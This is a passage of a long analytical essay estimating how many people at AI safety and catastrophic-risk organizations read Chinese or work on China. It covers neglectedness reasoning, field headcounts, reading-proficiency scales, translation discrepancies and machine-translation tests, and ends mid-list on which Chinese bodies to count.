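# How many people in AI safety and catastrophic-risk organizations read Chinese or work on China

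## The question and why anyone counts

A catastrophic-risk AI organization is one that exists mainly to reduce large-scale harm from advanced AI, or that has a named programme to do so. The harm might come from an AI system that its makers can no longer control, or from a biological weapon built with an AI system's help. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists about a hundred such organizations: charities, university groups, teams inside companies such as Google DeepMind, and government offices such as the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly all of them are in North America or Europe and work in English. China is one of the two leading developers of AI, and its regulations, technical standards and much of its expert debate are in Chinese. Nobody seems to have established how many people in these organizations can read that material, or how many work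 on China.

People who read Chinese matter partly because translation runs mostly one way. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI, has observed that Western coverage of AI is quickly translated for Chinese audiences, while Chinese coverage is not translated for Western audiences at the same rate. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a page from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, cites him on this. According to the Substack essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, people who don't read Chinese sometimes wrongly assume that nobody in China discusses the risks at all. Gabriel Wagner, Saad Siddiqui, Sarah Godek and Sarah Weiler, who compiled the *China x AI Reference list* (2025), warn that official English versions of Chinese government documents sometimes differ from the originals in ways that matter. They also expect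 that most of their audience, people who want to study China and AI safety, cannot read Chinese easily. This is slight evidence that the skill is rare, though the compilers did not measure it.

### Technical safety, governance and the China analysts

The *AI safety technical research career review*, a forum edition of an 80,000 Hours page, describes technical AI safety research as the search for technical ways to keep AI systems from behaving dangerously. Some researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal numbers (interpretability), and others test what a model can do before a company releases it (evaluation). AI governance is research and policy work on the rules, institutions and agreements that shape AI development. People in governance draft regulations, compare regulators, or arrange unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts.

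Governance work is more likely than technical work to require reading Chinese. An interpretability researcher can spend a whole career reading only English papers, since Chinese laboratories also publish many of their results in English. Someone who wants to know what a draft standard from Beijing requires has to read it or trust a translator. But some organizations do both kinds of work. The 2025 growth analysis puts 50 technical staff and 25 governance staff at the UK AI Security Institute, and it lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind under both categories.

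Those staff figures are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so three people who each spend a third of their week on AI safety count as one FTE. The growth analysis lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, at 25 FTEs. A researcher who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI, which would make the figure about six. The post's author answered that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each organization and might have guessed too high. The FTE is the wrong unit for counting Chinese readers, because a half-time researcher who reads Chinese reads it as well as a full-time one, but it is better suited to counting work on China.

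The other group in the comparison is general China analysts, or China watchers, who are paid to study contemporary China at a university, think tank, government or firm. Keller, Dornschneider-Elkink and Tung (2025), in *China Watchers*, built a worldwide list of experts on Chinese politics by asking known experts to name others. About two thirds of the people on the list work in academic institutions, 13 percent in think tanks and 6.5 percent in the news media. Fewer than a third are in the United States, and a fifth are in mainland China. Few China analysts study AI risk, but they matter here because they are the obvious people for AI safety organizations to recruit, and some of their existing work may serve the same purpose as those organizations' own work on China.

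### The argument from neglectedness

Funders and job-seekers care about headcounts largely because of an argument that circulates in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, devised the framework behind it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets it out in quantities. The good that one extra person does on a problem is the product of three terms:

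$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}} \times \frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The terms are called scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is one divided by the number of people already working on the problem. One more person increases a field of 100 by 1 percent and a field of 10,000 by 0.01 percent. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale where a tenfold difference in staff changes the score by two points, so a problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 and a problem with 1,000 gets 6.

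The argument depends on diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals find less to do, and 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, with each doubling of effort producing the same amount of progress. The argument also depends on the problem being neglected for bad reasons, such as other people not caring about future generations. Finally, the three terms have to describe the same problem, and it is easy to break that condition here. "Chinese readers at AI safety organizations" is a very narrow category, and narrow categories always look neglected. Dividing the importance of all AI risk by the number of people in that category gives a huge and meaningless answer.

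Some work helps with a problem without aiming to. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. It counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness and adjusts for indirect effort under solvability, because doubling the direct effort solves less where outsiders have already tried the promising approaches. China analysts' work is indirect effort. If a university specialist on Chinese regulation has already explained how a rule works, an AI organization that hires its own staff member to read Chinese gains less than the headcount suggests.

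The usual reservation is that a small field may be small because little can be done in it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health but is studied at only a handful of research institutes, partly because many scientists think it too hard. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another forum post, models this concern. In the model, a cause produces good equal to $(p+u)\ln r$, where $r$ is the resources others have already committed, $p$ is the cause's importance and tractability as a funder sees them, and $u$ is the part the funder can't see. One more unit of resources then adds $(p+u)/r$. If everyone else chose causes at random, $u$ would average zero and a smaller $r$ would raise the expected return. If other people can see some of $u$ and act on it, a small $r$ is a sign that $u$ is negative, which removes part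 of the apparent advantage. If the others share the funder's values and know everything the funder knows, every cause that gets money is equally good at the margin and the count carries no information.

It matters why few people do this work. Some of the reasons look like obstacles. Schneider and Prasad (2022), in *War between the US and China*, argue that the career path for young China researchers in the United States is broken. A think-tank veteran who commented on their post agreed, adding that new money at think tanks tends to go to senior scholars and research trips. 80,000 Hours notes that Americans with close ties to China can lose a security clearance, and that in 2021 Beijing sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country. Obstacles like these would keep the numbers down however valuable the work was. But they also limit what a new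 entrant can achieve, since someone who can't get a security clearance has fewer ways to influence governments.

Other testimony suggests low tractability. A longtime China-focused CIA analyst, whose comments Schneider posted under the piece, thought that lack of understanding was not a major cause of the risk of war between the two countries, and that material interests and ideology drive policy far more than analysis does. The analyst still favoured paying for better analysis because it is cheap. Another commenter found it plausible that the median think-tank piece has roughly no effect. This exchange was about war, and nobody in it offered a measurement. On AI, 80,000 Hours expects the median person who works on coordination between China and the West to have little impact, but recommends the path because a few could have a great deal. I think this testimony is enough to stop us from inferring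 high value per person from the small number of people, but not enough to show that the value per person is low.

Returns may also rise before they fall. In an interview excerpted in *A cause can be too neglected*, the philosopher Will MacAskill describes an S-curve, in which the first people to work on a new subject don't yet know what to do about it but make later entrants more productive. 80,000 Hours concedes that this might hold at very small scales. It may hold for China work in AI organizations. 80,000 Hours warns that a China specialist at one of the long-term-focused research groups would probably have to propose and run projects with little direction. Someone who reads Chinese but has no colleague to help check a translation or judge which ministry's document matters may well get less done than the fifth member of a team.

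A job-seeker also can't tell from a low headcount whether organizations can't find qualified people or have no posts. 80,000 Hours has supported both explanations. In its general China guide, it reports that organizations struggle to find people who know about both China and effective altruism. In its AI review, it is uncertain how much capacity the research groups have for full-time China staff, and thinks full-time translation jobs in the area could be hard to find. Funders would pay for training if they thought qualified people were scarce, or for salaries if they thought posts were.

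### From the 2018 guide to the present figures

The question goes back at least to that general guide, which Todd and Tse (2018) published as *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*. 80,000 Hours has since revised it and retitled it *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. The current version sets a target of at least 10 people in the effective altruism community with good knowledge of the area, meaning three years or more spent studying it or living in China. The suggested split is four people on AI, two on biological risk, two on foreign relations and one elsewhere, which adds up to nine. 80,000 Hours suggests that reaching the target might take 30 or more people seriously trying the path and a network of over 100. The guide gives no baseline, only that several people were already on the path and that a WeChat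 group for the Chinese-speaking community had around 100 members.

In February 2022, 80,000 Hours published a review devoted to AI, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*. The original version said that the number of organizations doing promising work in and with China "appears to have increased" since the 2018 guide. Its evidence was thin, consisting of job adverts from the Beijing Academy of AI asking for experience in interpretability, a new research centre at Tsinghua University, and a survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers, 71 percent of whom rated concern about AI safety in China as moderate. The current version no longer says "appears" and has better examples. Laboratories in Shanghai and at Peking University now publish safety research on frontier systems, and a group of leading institutions has formed a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).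 80,000 Hours dates it to 2024 and the growth analysis to 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called its emergence a victory for a group of Chinese policy entrepreneurs who had long warned about catastrophic AI risks.

Other sources suggest the same thing. In an older forum thread, *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*, a commenter named two main organizations, Tianxia and Concordia Consulting. The 2025 growth analysis has five entries based in China, all started in 2020 or later, and a commenter who works in academic safety research told its author to look for more among Chinese research institutes. The revised general guide still includes the claim that no Chinese organization explicitly works on long-term AI safety, which 80,000 Hours' own AI review contradicts.

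The list of organizations has been updated, but the headcount has not. Both versions of the AI review put the number of people working full time on coordination between China and the West at under 100 "as of 2021". The growth analysis estimates that the whole field grew from about 400 FTEs in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, and that non-technical work such as governance grew from 100 to 500. Even if the 80,000 Hours figure was accurate for 2021, most people now in governance joined later.

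None of the other published figures can replace it, because each measures something different. 80,000 Hours counted people by the purpose of their work, regardless of language. Schneider and Prasad's figure of about 700 covers people in the United States, outside government, who research anything to do with China for a living. Keller and colleagues had listed 2,200 people by March 2024, all of whom other experts consider experts on Chinese politics. The growth analysis counts safety workers but does not record which languages they read. A researcher who grew up in Chengdu, works on interpretability at a catastrophic-risk AI organization in London and reads Chinese technical blogs would be included only in the growth analysis, as one FTE with no language recorded.

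The National Committee on United States-China Relations wrote five survey-based reports over 25 years on China-related work at American academic centres, think tanks and NGOs, which US foundations requested and paid for. No public equivalent has turned up for AI safety organizations. A web search in late 2026 for a count of their Mandarin speakers or Chinese readers found none, and the closest result was the 80,000 Hours review with its 2021 estimate. One search can't rule out an unpublished survey held by a funder, and the National Committee's five reports also remained internal documents.

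## Reading Chinese and working on China are different things

Anyone who wants to make the missing count has to choose what to count. A Chinese reader is a person who can work from Chinese-language professional documents without relying on a translation. A China-focused person spends more than half of their working time on China, whatever languages they read. Reading is a skill that people take with them from job to job, while China focus describes what somebody's present job consists of. A person can have either without the other, which gives four groups:

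| | More than half of working time on China | Half or less |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Chinese professional documents | An analyst who follows Beijing's draft AI standards in the original | An interpretability researcher who grew up in Chengdu and never works on China |
| Needs a translation | A policy analyst who writes about US-China relations from translated sources | Everyone else, probably most of the field |

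A director who must know by tomorrow what a new Chinese draft standard requires needs someone from the top row. A funder who asks how much effort already goes into China needs the left-hand column, because neglectedness depends on the work people do, not on skills they don't use. The 80,000 Hours estimate of under 100 people belongs in that column because it counted people by the purpose of their work.

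### How well a reader has to read

US government agencies rate language ability on the Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR) scale, which runs from 0 to 5, with "plus" levels for people who clearly exceed one level but don't meet the next. In the current draft of the reading scale, the ILR's *Language Skill Level Descriptions*, a reader at level 2+ gets the main points and some key details of a text but doesn't always fully understand formal or professional writing. That isn't enough for a regulation, where one clause can decide whether a duty falls on every AI service or only on those open to the public. A person at level 3 reads accurately on professional topics, knows the technical vocabulary of their own specialty and only occasionally misreads a complex sentence. Level 3 is a reasonable threshold for regulations and technical standards, provided the reader knows the field.

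Party documents require a higher reading level. According to the same descriptions, a level 3 reader may miss nuance and has trouble with texts that depend on cultural knowledge. Level 3+ readers sometimes catch the subtleties, but only level 4 readers understand what a text implies in its political context and usually notice when the writer shifts register. For example, 共同富裕 ("common prosperity") contains no difficult words, but The Loop's *Lost in translation* recounts that Western commentators feared it announced a return to socialism, while Chinese officials insisted that it meant neither egalitarianism nor robbing the rich. A level 3 reader could translate the slogan correctly and still not know which interpretation to believe.

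Matching the levels to documents is a judgement call, because the level descriptions mention neither regulations nor Party texts. Their wording may also change, since the Interagency Language Roundtable presents it as a proposal. A working group of federal employees developed the proposal between 2014 and 2021.

Outside the US government, people are more likely to cite one of two other scales. The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) has six levels, from A1 to C2. At C1, the nearest, though inexact, equivalent of ILR level 3, a reader can handle long, complex factual texts and specialised articles. China's test for foreign learners, the HSK, had six levels until a 2021 reform introduced nine. The Chinese testing authority equated the old level 6 with C2, but associations of Chinese teachers in Germany and France objected that it was lower. "HSK 6" on a CV therefore isn't enough to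 tell whether someone can read a Chinese regulation.

These certificates are of little use for assessing native speakers, who have no reason to take the tests. Somebody who finished secondary school in China will nearly always read above level 3, but may not know how a binding regulation differs from a recommended standard, which is a matter of expertise rather than language. A child of Chinese emigrants may speak Mandarin at home but be unable to read a newspaper, so spoken Mandarin shouldn't count as reading Chinese.

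### Five hard cases

The researcher from Chengdu who does interpretability in London clearly reads Chinese and clearly does not work on China. It is unclear how useful their Chinese is to the organization. They could check a translated paragraph for a colleague in ten minutes, but nobody pays them to follow Chinese policy, and they may not want to. If they spend an hour a month on such favours, they add one person to the organization's count of Chinese readers but very little to its work on China.

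Conversely, a policy analyst can work on China without reading Chinese, by relying on translations. Such analysts can do good work, particularly on American policy toward China, where most of the documents are in English. When they write about China itself, they depend on other people's choice of what to translate. *Interpret: China* is a translation archive run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* compares 335 of its Chinese texts with their English versions and finds that the archive shapes its readers' picture of China more by which texts it selects than by distorting them in translation. Selection matters a good deal on AI risk, because most of the statements by Chinese scientists collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* appeared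 in Chinese on local platforms, and many were speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Huang Tiejun, who later led the Beijing Academy of AI, was writing in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, so an analyst who knew only the official English documents would date Chinese interest in the subject several years too late.

The translation of a single phrase can also affect an analysis. CSIS's *Translation Matters* traces important conclusions in a 2020 State Department planning paper on China to one translation of a Chinese phrase, and recommends that experts routinely check each other's translations of key terms. An analyst who can't read Chinese can ask someone else to check a translation, but first has to suspect that it needs checking.

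A full-time translator of Chinese AI policy into English is both a reader and China-focused. It makes sense to count someone who translates English alignment papers into Chinese as both, too. That case is less obvious because the papers aren't about China, but the work exists only to reach people there. Someone who translates between Chinese and English for a laboratory's product team is a reader with no China focus.

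A part-time affiliate, such as a university specialist on Chinese law who gives one day a week to a catastrophic-risk AI organization, counts as one reader but adds only 0.2 FTEs of China work. Counting them as a whole China-focused person would overstate that work five times. The "more than half" rule can also undercount. Four governance researchers who each spend 40 percent of their week on China do 1.6 FTEs of China work, but none of them would count as China-focused. A good count gives both FTEs and the number of people.

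The last case is a safety researcher in Beijing. Testing whether a language model resists being switched off isn't work on China just because the researcher lives there, but drafting a Chinese national AI standard is. People who do either kind of work may belong to the same network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, ranging from university groups and the Shanghai AI Laboratory to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. Virtually everyone at these institutions reads Chinese. Including their staff would multiply the number of readers without helping anyone in London or Washington understand a Chinese document, so people based in mainland China should be counted separately.

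### Readers probably outnumber China-focused staff

Many AI researchers grew up in China. MacroPolo, the former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, estimated how many in its *Global AI Talent Tracker*. It classified researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by the country of their first degree. In the 2022 edition, 47 percent of the top fifth of researchers had studied in China as undergraduates, up from 29 percent in 2019. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, the share was 38 percent, about the same as the share with American first degrees.

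A first degree from a Chinese university is a good sign that a person reads Chinese well, but counting these degrees misses readers who grew up in Taiwan, Singapore or Chinese-speaking families elsewhere and studied in the West. A larger problem is that catastrophic-risk AI organizations differ from the pool of NeurIPS authors. They are more British and American, recruit partly through effective altruism and in some cases require security clearance. The share in these organizations is probably well below 38 percent.

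That share could be far lower and still produce more readers than China specialists. The 2025 growth analysis implies about 600 technical FTEs. If one in ten of those people read Chinese, a figure chosen only for illustration, technical teams alone would have about 60 readers, not counting governance teams, where the China specialists are. Nearly all of the 60 would be in the top right-hand cell of the table. A funder could therefore have an accurate count of the people in AI safety who know Chinese and learn almost nothing from it about how many people are studying Chinese AI policy.

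### Whether machine translation makes readers unnecessary

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) found in *Lost in translation* that translator employment fell in the American labour markets where more people adopted Google Translate, and that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills in general. An AI organization that would once have hired someone who reads Chinese may now paste the document into a language model. If that works, the top row of the table matters much less.

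The word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator, human or machine, has to choose one English word each time. 国家安全 is national security and 网络安全 is cybersecurity, while at the international AI summits 安全 plainly meant AI safety. DigiChina points out that Chinese policy thinking about AI 安全 has a history of its own, and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published a framework for AI security in 2018. Chinese standards bodies have issued both an "AI Safety Governance Framework" and "Basic security requirements" for generative AI services. Both Chinese titles contain 安全, but someone who searches the English titles for "safety" will find only the first. Translation also changed the association's name, which is a "development and safety research network" in Chinese but an association for "safety and development" in English.

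Careful readers have long distrusted China's official English translations. Bell's *'Translators and traitors'* (2022) warns that the Chinese foreign ministry's translations vary in quality and are often based on edited paraphrases of what an official said. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called Beijing's translations "never right" and told colleagues to check the original Chinese, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Never right'* (2025). How often do the versions differ, and does it matter when they do?

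In *What is Lost in Translation?* (2022), Sabine Mokry, then a doctoral candidate at Leiden University, compared selected passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents with their official English translations. The documents were issued between 2013 and 2019, and the passages concerned the government's world view, goals and means. She sorted the differences into three types. Minor differences don't change the meaning, as when "international situation" becomes "world". Differences in degree keep the meaning but change its strength. For example, the Chinese report to the 19th Party Congress refers to pushing forward the establishment of a community of shared future, while the English refers only to building one. Substantive differences change the meaning, often because one version leaves something out. For example, the Chinese text of Xi Jinping's speech at the 2016 G20 summit described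 problems in the international environment at length, and the English omitted the description.

More than half of the 91 documents contained some difference between the Chinese and English versions, and almost half contained at least one difference of degree or substance. In *What's Lost in Translation?*, a commentary on the paper, Mokry reports that 91 percent of the substantive differences and 68 percent of the differences of degree changed the intentions the text signalled. In 70 percent of the substantive cases, the Chinese version expressed more ambition to change existing international rules. All the Party Congress reports contained differences, with about three of degree in each, while most of the domestic speeches by Xi and the foreign ministers contained none. These rates may not apply to AI regulations, because the sample consists of foreign policy statements, which Beijing writes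 partly for foreign audiences. Many Chinese AI documents have no official English version.

Mokry then ran the Chinese originals through Google Translate and DeepL, and both did well. They captured every difference in degree that she had found. Google captured 94.7 percent of the substantive differences and DeepL 97.4 percent, which would fit a total of 38, with Google missing two and DeepL one. Both missed a difference in a 2019 policy paper, which described China as a great power (大国) that had suffered humiliation in the Chinese version and merely as a country in the English.

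So a person who can't read Chinese could have found nearly all of these discrepancies by comparing a machine translation with the official one. They would also have found many harmless differences, since translations rarely match word for word. Mokry already knew where to look, so her test doesn't show whether that person could have told which differences mattered.

*Lost in translation*, an article from Australia's Lowy Institute, argues that AI makes people who read Chinese more necessary in intelligence work. Agencies use AI to sort more material than their staff could read. Xinhua, China's state news agency, publishes some 15,000 articles a day in 11 languages. Analysts never see what the system ranks low, and if none of them reads Mandarin, they all work from the same summaries and share the same blind spots. The article gives the example of a stock diplomatic phrase, that both sides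 should "meet each other halfway", which sounds like an offer of compromise. During the diplomatic freeze of 2020–22, Beijing used it to blame Australia and demand that Canberra change course.

The article quotes Mokry's 70 percent but leaves out how well the translation programs did in the same study. It partly anticipates the objection, because picking out the important item among thousands is a different job from comparing two versions of one document. But it doesn't test how well AI does that job, and a current language model may well interpret "halfway" correctly in Chinese diplomacy. The argument about checking is stronger. *Lost in Translation* (Ruo, Knockel and Reichert, 2024) studied censorship in the translation services of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Youdao. If a program silently dropped a politically sensitive sentence, the English output would look complete, and only somebody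 who could read the original would notice.

Researchers have more recently tested whether language models can understand Chinese policy, not only translate it. The results depend on the task, and models do very well at extracting facts from a text. In *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models turn biographies of political figures from China, the United States and other rich countries into structured data. The models matched or beat human experts when the source text was short and well chosen. They did worse on long collections in several languages, unless another AI step had first condensed the text.

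Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLLM*, gave 11 models about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policy. Ten of the 11 scored lower on China, by at most about five percentage points. The gap came from questions that required models to recall dates and terms or explain the interests and institutions behind a policy. On questions that applied a policy to a practical case, ten of the 11 scored higher on China. An analyst with the document open doesn't need the model to recall its date, so these results are more encouraging for machine-assisted work than the average scores suggest.

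The hardest test is also the closest to what an analyst of Chinese AI policy does. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) tests whether language models can tell, for 1,000 pairs of Chinese policy directives, if the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one, or concerned something else. These changes can be hard to spot. Beijing introduced Zero-COVID as epidemic control in 2020, for example, and lifted it in 2022 in the language of economic growth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.26 and 0.28 for agreement with expert labels on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts, compared with each other on 119 pairs, reached 0.53.

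The two figures don't measure the same thing, so they don't show a clear win for people. The models were scored against labels from an early round, when annotators had instructions to call two directives unrelated only if their subjects clearly differed. The two experts followed a stricter rule written later. Each expert agreed with the early labels on whether a pair was related at all in only 43 to 45 percent of cases, so neither can have matched the full five-way label more often than that. The four models matched it 42 to 44 percent of the time. On this evidence, the experts would have done about as badly on the models' test. When both experts thought that a policy had continued, broadened or narrowed, they agreed on which in only 7 of 20 cases.

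A smaller open model that Chang and colleagues trained on the expert labels did reach 0.52. Part of that gain must come from learning the annotators' conventions. Even so, the training needed people who could read and judge 1,000 pairs of directives in Chinese. When Chang and colleagues applied the model to Chinese AI policy, they found 1,147 expansions and 86 restrictions in the Xi era, which suggests that Beijing has not only been tightening. Someone who reads no Chinese cannot check that result against the directives.

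With machine translation, few organizations now need a Chinese reader to get the gist of a regulation, but they need someone who can tell when the gist is wrong. A researcher should therefore count as a Chinese reader if they could catch a translation program's mistakes, even if they run every document through one. One such person can check the work of many colleagues, but ten readers in a single laboratory are of little use to a governance group that has none, so how readers are spread across organizations may matter more than the total.

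## Which organizations belong in the count

Finding out how people who read Chinese are spread across organizations requires a list of those organizations. Estimating a total from a sample also requires knowing how many people work at them. If 10 percent of a sample works on China, that means 10 people in a field of 100 and 100 people in a field of 1,000. The most detailed public list is in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which Stephen McAleese posted in September 2025 to update his 2022 count.

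### McAleese's two counts

In 2022 McAleese estimated that 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work. His 2025 summary lists 70 technical organizations with 629 FTEs and 49 non-technical organizations with 500 FTEs. Of the technical organizations, 67 were still active, with 604 FTEs. The non-technical category covers advocacy as well as governance, so it includes campaigners such as Pause AI.

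McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organizations, then visited their websites himself. For each one, he checked the team page, LinkedIn, and the organization's publications and their authors. He called the final figure "an intuitive guess based on this information". The non-technical table under the post has 45 entries totaling 489 FTEs, slightly below the total in the summary, and 19 of the entries are exactly 5 or 10.

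The non-technical figure grew fivefold in three years, or about 70 percent a year, but a line McAleese fitted to his 2025 data shows growth of only about 30 percent a year. Some of the difference comes from changes in what he counted. In 2022 he was counting researchers, and commenters persuaded him to cut the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 10 people to 4. In 2025 he counted 25 there. Some of the growth is real. For example, the European AI Office, his largest non-technical entry at 50 FTEs, opened in 2024.

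### What commenters found wrong

One reader noticed that Apart Research, a safety research group, appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese merged the two into a single entry of 30. The rows of the technical table now add up to 629, but the total listed at the bottom is still 645.

Other readers questioned individual entries. McAleese put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10, but a researcher there estimated 18 technical FTEs. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30 on the list. A third was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. McAleese replied that he had worked from the companies' research agendas and publications, had included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and might have missed many people who work on safety some of the time. Together with the Leverhulme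 correction, these comments suggest that the technical entries are too low and some of the non-technical ones too high. This matters here because most people working on China are probably on the non-technical side.

The most serious objection was that the whole count might be 50 to 100 percent too low. McAleese's 2022 post estimated that fewer than 50 technical researchers were working in 2016, but his 2025 post estimated more than 100 for the same year. The commenter inferred that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and must still be missing many. McAleese thought longer lists were one reason for the change, but he had also changed his method. The old model assumed that each organization began with one FTE and grew linearly to its present size. The new model assumes that each organization has been its present size since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety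 staff at Google DeepMind in 2010.

The change of method is enough to explain the jump. The 2025 table gives 108 technical FTEs for 2016 under the new rule and about 34 under the old one, so the revision for 2016 is not evidence that organizations are missing today. McAleese's fitted growth rates are also probably too low, because his estimates for the early years are too high. He accepted that this was true of 2015, for which his model gives around 50 FTEs, while a commenter who was in the field at the time remembered at most 30 people.

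There is better evidence that the list is missing organizations. One commenter thought it left out dozens that do at least some AI safety work, and McAleese answered that he had never come across the ones the commenter named. The list also lacks the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank devoted to the subject. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out, and McAleese agreed, that a count of people at AI safety organizations leaves out the many academics who do the same work without the label. Omitting them matters less for counting who reads Chinese at these organizations, because a professor outside them isn't on hand to check translations for the staff.

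McAleese doesn't seem to have published a 2026 edition. If his growth rates of 21 percent for technical staff and 30 percent for non-technical staff had held for another year, the field would have had roughly 1,380 FTEs in September 2026. Nobody has checked that figure against actual organizations, so the 2025 list is still the better starting point.

### Think tanks, governments and companies

A few types of organization are hard to classify, and some of them employ a large share of the people who work on China. The hardest are think tanks that work only partly on AI safety or catastrophic risk. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, for example, studies the security implications of emerging technologies in general, including biotechnology. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* estimates how many American jobs involve developing AI, which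 has little to do with catastrophic risk. McAleese lists CSET at 20 FTEs. When he listed it at 10 in 2022, one commenter claimed to know that well under 10 of its researchers focused on safety.

But people who study catastrophic risk in China depend on CSET. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 review of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, cites CSET's English translation of a Chinese standard for generative AI. Its advice against working with Peng Cheng Lab, a Chinese research institution with close military links, also relies on a CSET survey. Excluding CSET because its remit is too wide would leave out the people who did that work.

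The Carnegie Endowment is a similar case, but McAleese doesn't list it. Its China AI Initiative draws on Chinese-language sources and fieldwork, and is part of a programme that covers AI, cyber attacks, influence operations and biotechnology. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie paper, uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents to explain how concern about catastrophic risk reached an official-looking body in Beijing. This work fits the subject closely. RAND, a large American research organization with a long history in defence, is also missing from the list. It does research on AI security alongside work on health and education, and including its whole staff would add well over a thousand people, nearly all of them irrelevant to this count.

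For an organization like Carnegie, the sensible rule is to count only the relevant programme. Applying the rule takes judgement, because Carnegie's programme studies Chinese AI in general and catastrophic risk is only one of its topics. A researcher there who spends the year on Chinese chip subsidies works on China but arguably not on catastrophic risk, while a colleague who spends it on frontier AI safety in China works on both.

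Government AI institutes are easier to classify, although they differ in purpose. According to Singer and colleagues, some focus on immediate harms such as privacy violations and biased systems, and others on catastrophic risks such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The British and American institutes belong in the second group because they test models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. McAleese lists 75 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European AI Office has a wider role because it also supervises the ordinary application of EU law to AI. Intelligence agencies and foreign ministries employ many more people who read Chinese, but these organizations don't exist to reduce AI risk, so their staff belong with the general China analysts.

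At AI companies, it is hard to decide who does safety work. McAleese counts 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including 20 in governance at the first two. He lists no governance staff at Anthropic, and when a commenter objected, he promised to add more companies. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gave a much higher estimate from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It found 119 at Anthropic alone, about three times McAleese's 40.

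Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Mint that the figures were too low, though none offered better ones. Anthropic said this was because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. But Glass.ai counted broadly, including fellows on temporary contracts, people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws), and staff who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. Many of these people would fall outside a definition based on large-scale harm. The two estimates are also about six months apart, at companies that were growing fast.

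Counting 373 people at companies instead of 105 would probably change the number of people working on China less than the gap suggests, because the extra 268 are mostly engineers and researchers. If one in ten of them read Chinese, the same illustrative rate as before, they would add about 27 Chinese readers but hardly anyone whose job is to follow Chinese policy.

### Safety bodies inside China

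McAleese's five entries in China total 45 FTEs: the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence (12), Yaodong Yang's research group at Peking University (10), the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) (10), Concordia AI (8) and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (5). That is 4 percent of the active field, but nearly all of these people presumably read Chinese. At the illustrative rate of one Chinese reader in ten elsewhere, including them would raise the number of Chinese readers by over 40 percent.

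CnAISDA probably shouldn't be an entry, because it isn't a new agency with its own workforce. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Unlike the British and American institutes, it shows few signs of testing AI models, and its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leaders say that the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but couldn't establish the exact relationship. The ten people McAleese counts most likely have their main jobs at member institutions, so a count that also covered those institutions would include them twice.

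Counting all of the members' staff would be worse. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and is the lead coordinating body for more than twenty organizations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Another of its arms serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues call the center the most surprising participant and suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development.

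A programme-by-programme rule works better, but the programmes are hard to separate from their surroundings. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended five bodies as the most promising partners for foreign safety institutes, and none of the five exists mainly to reduce catastrophic risk:

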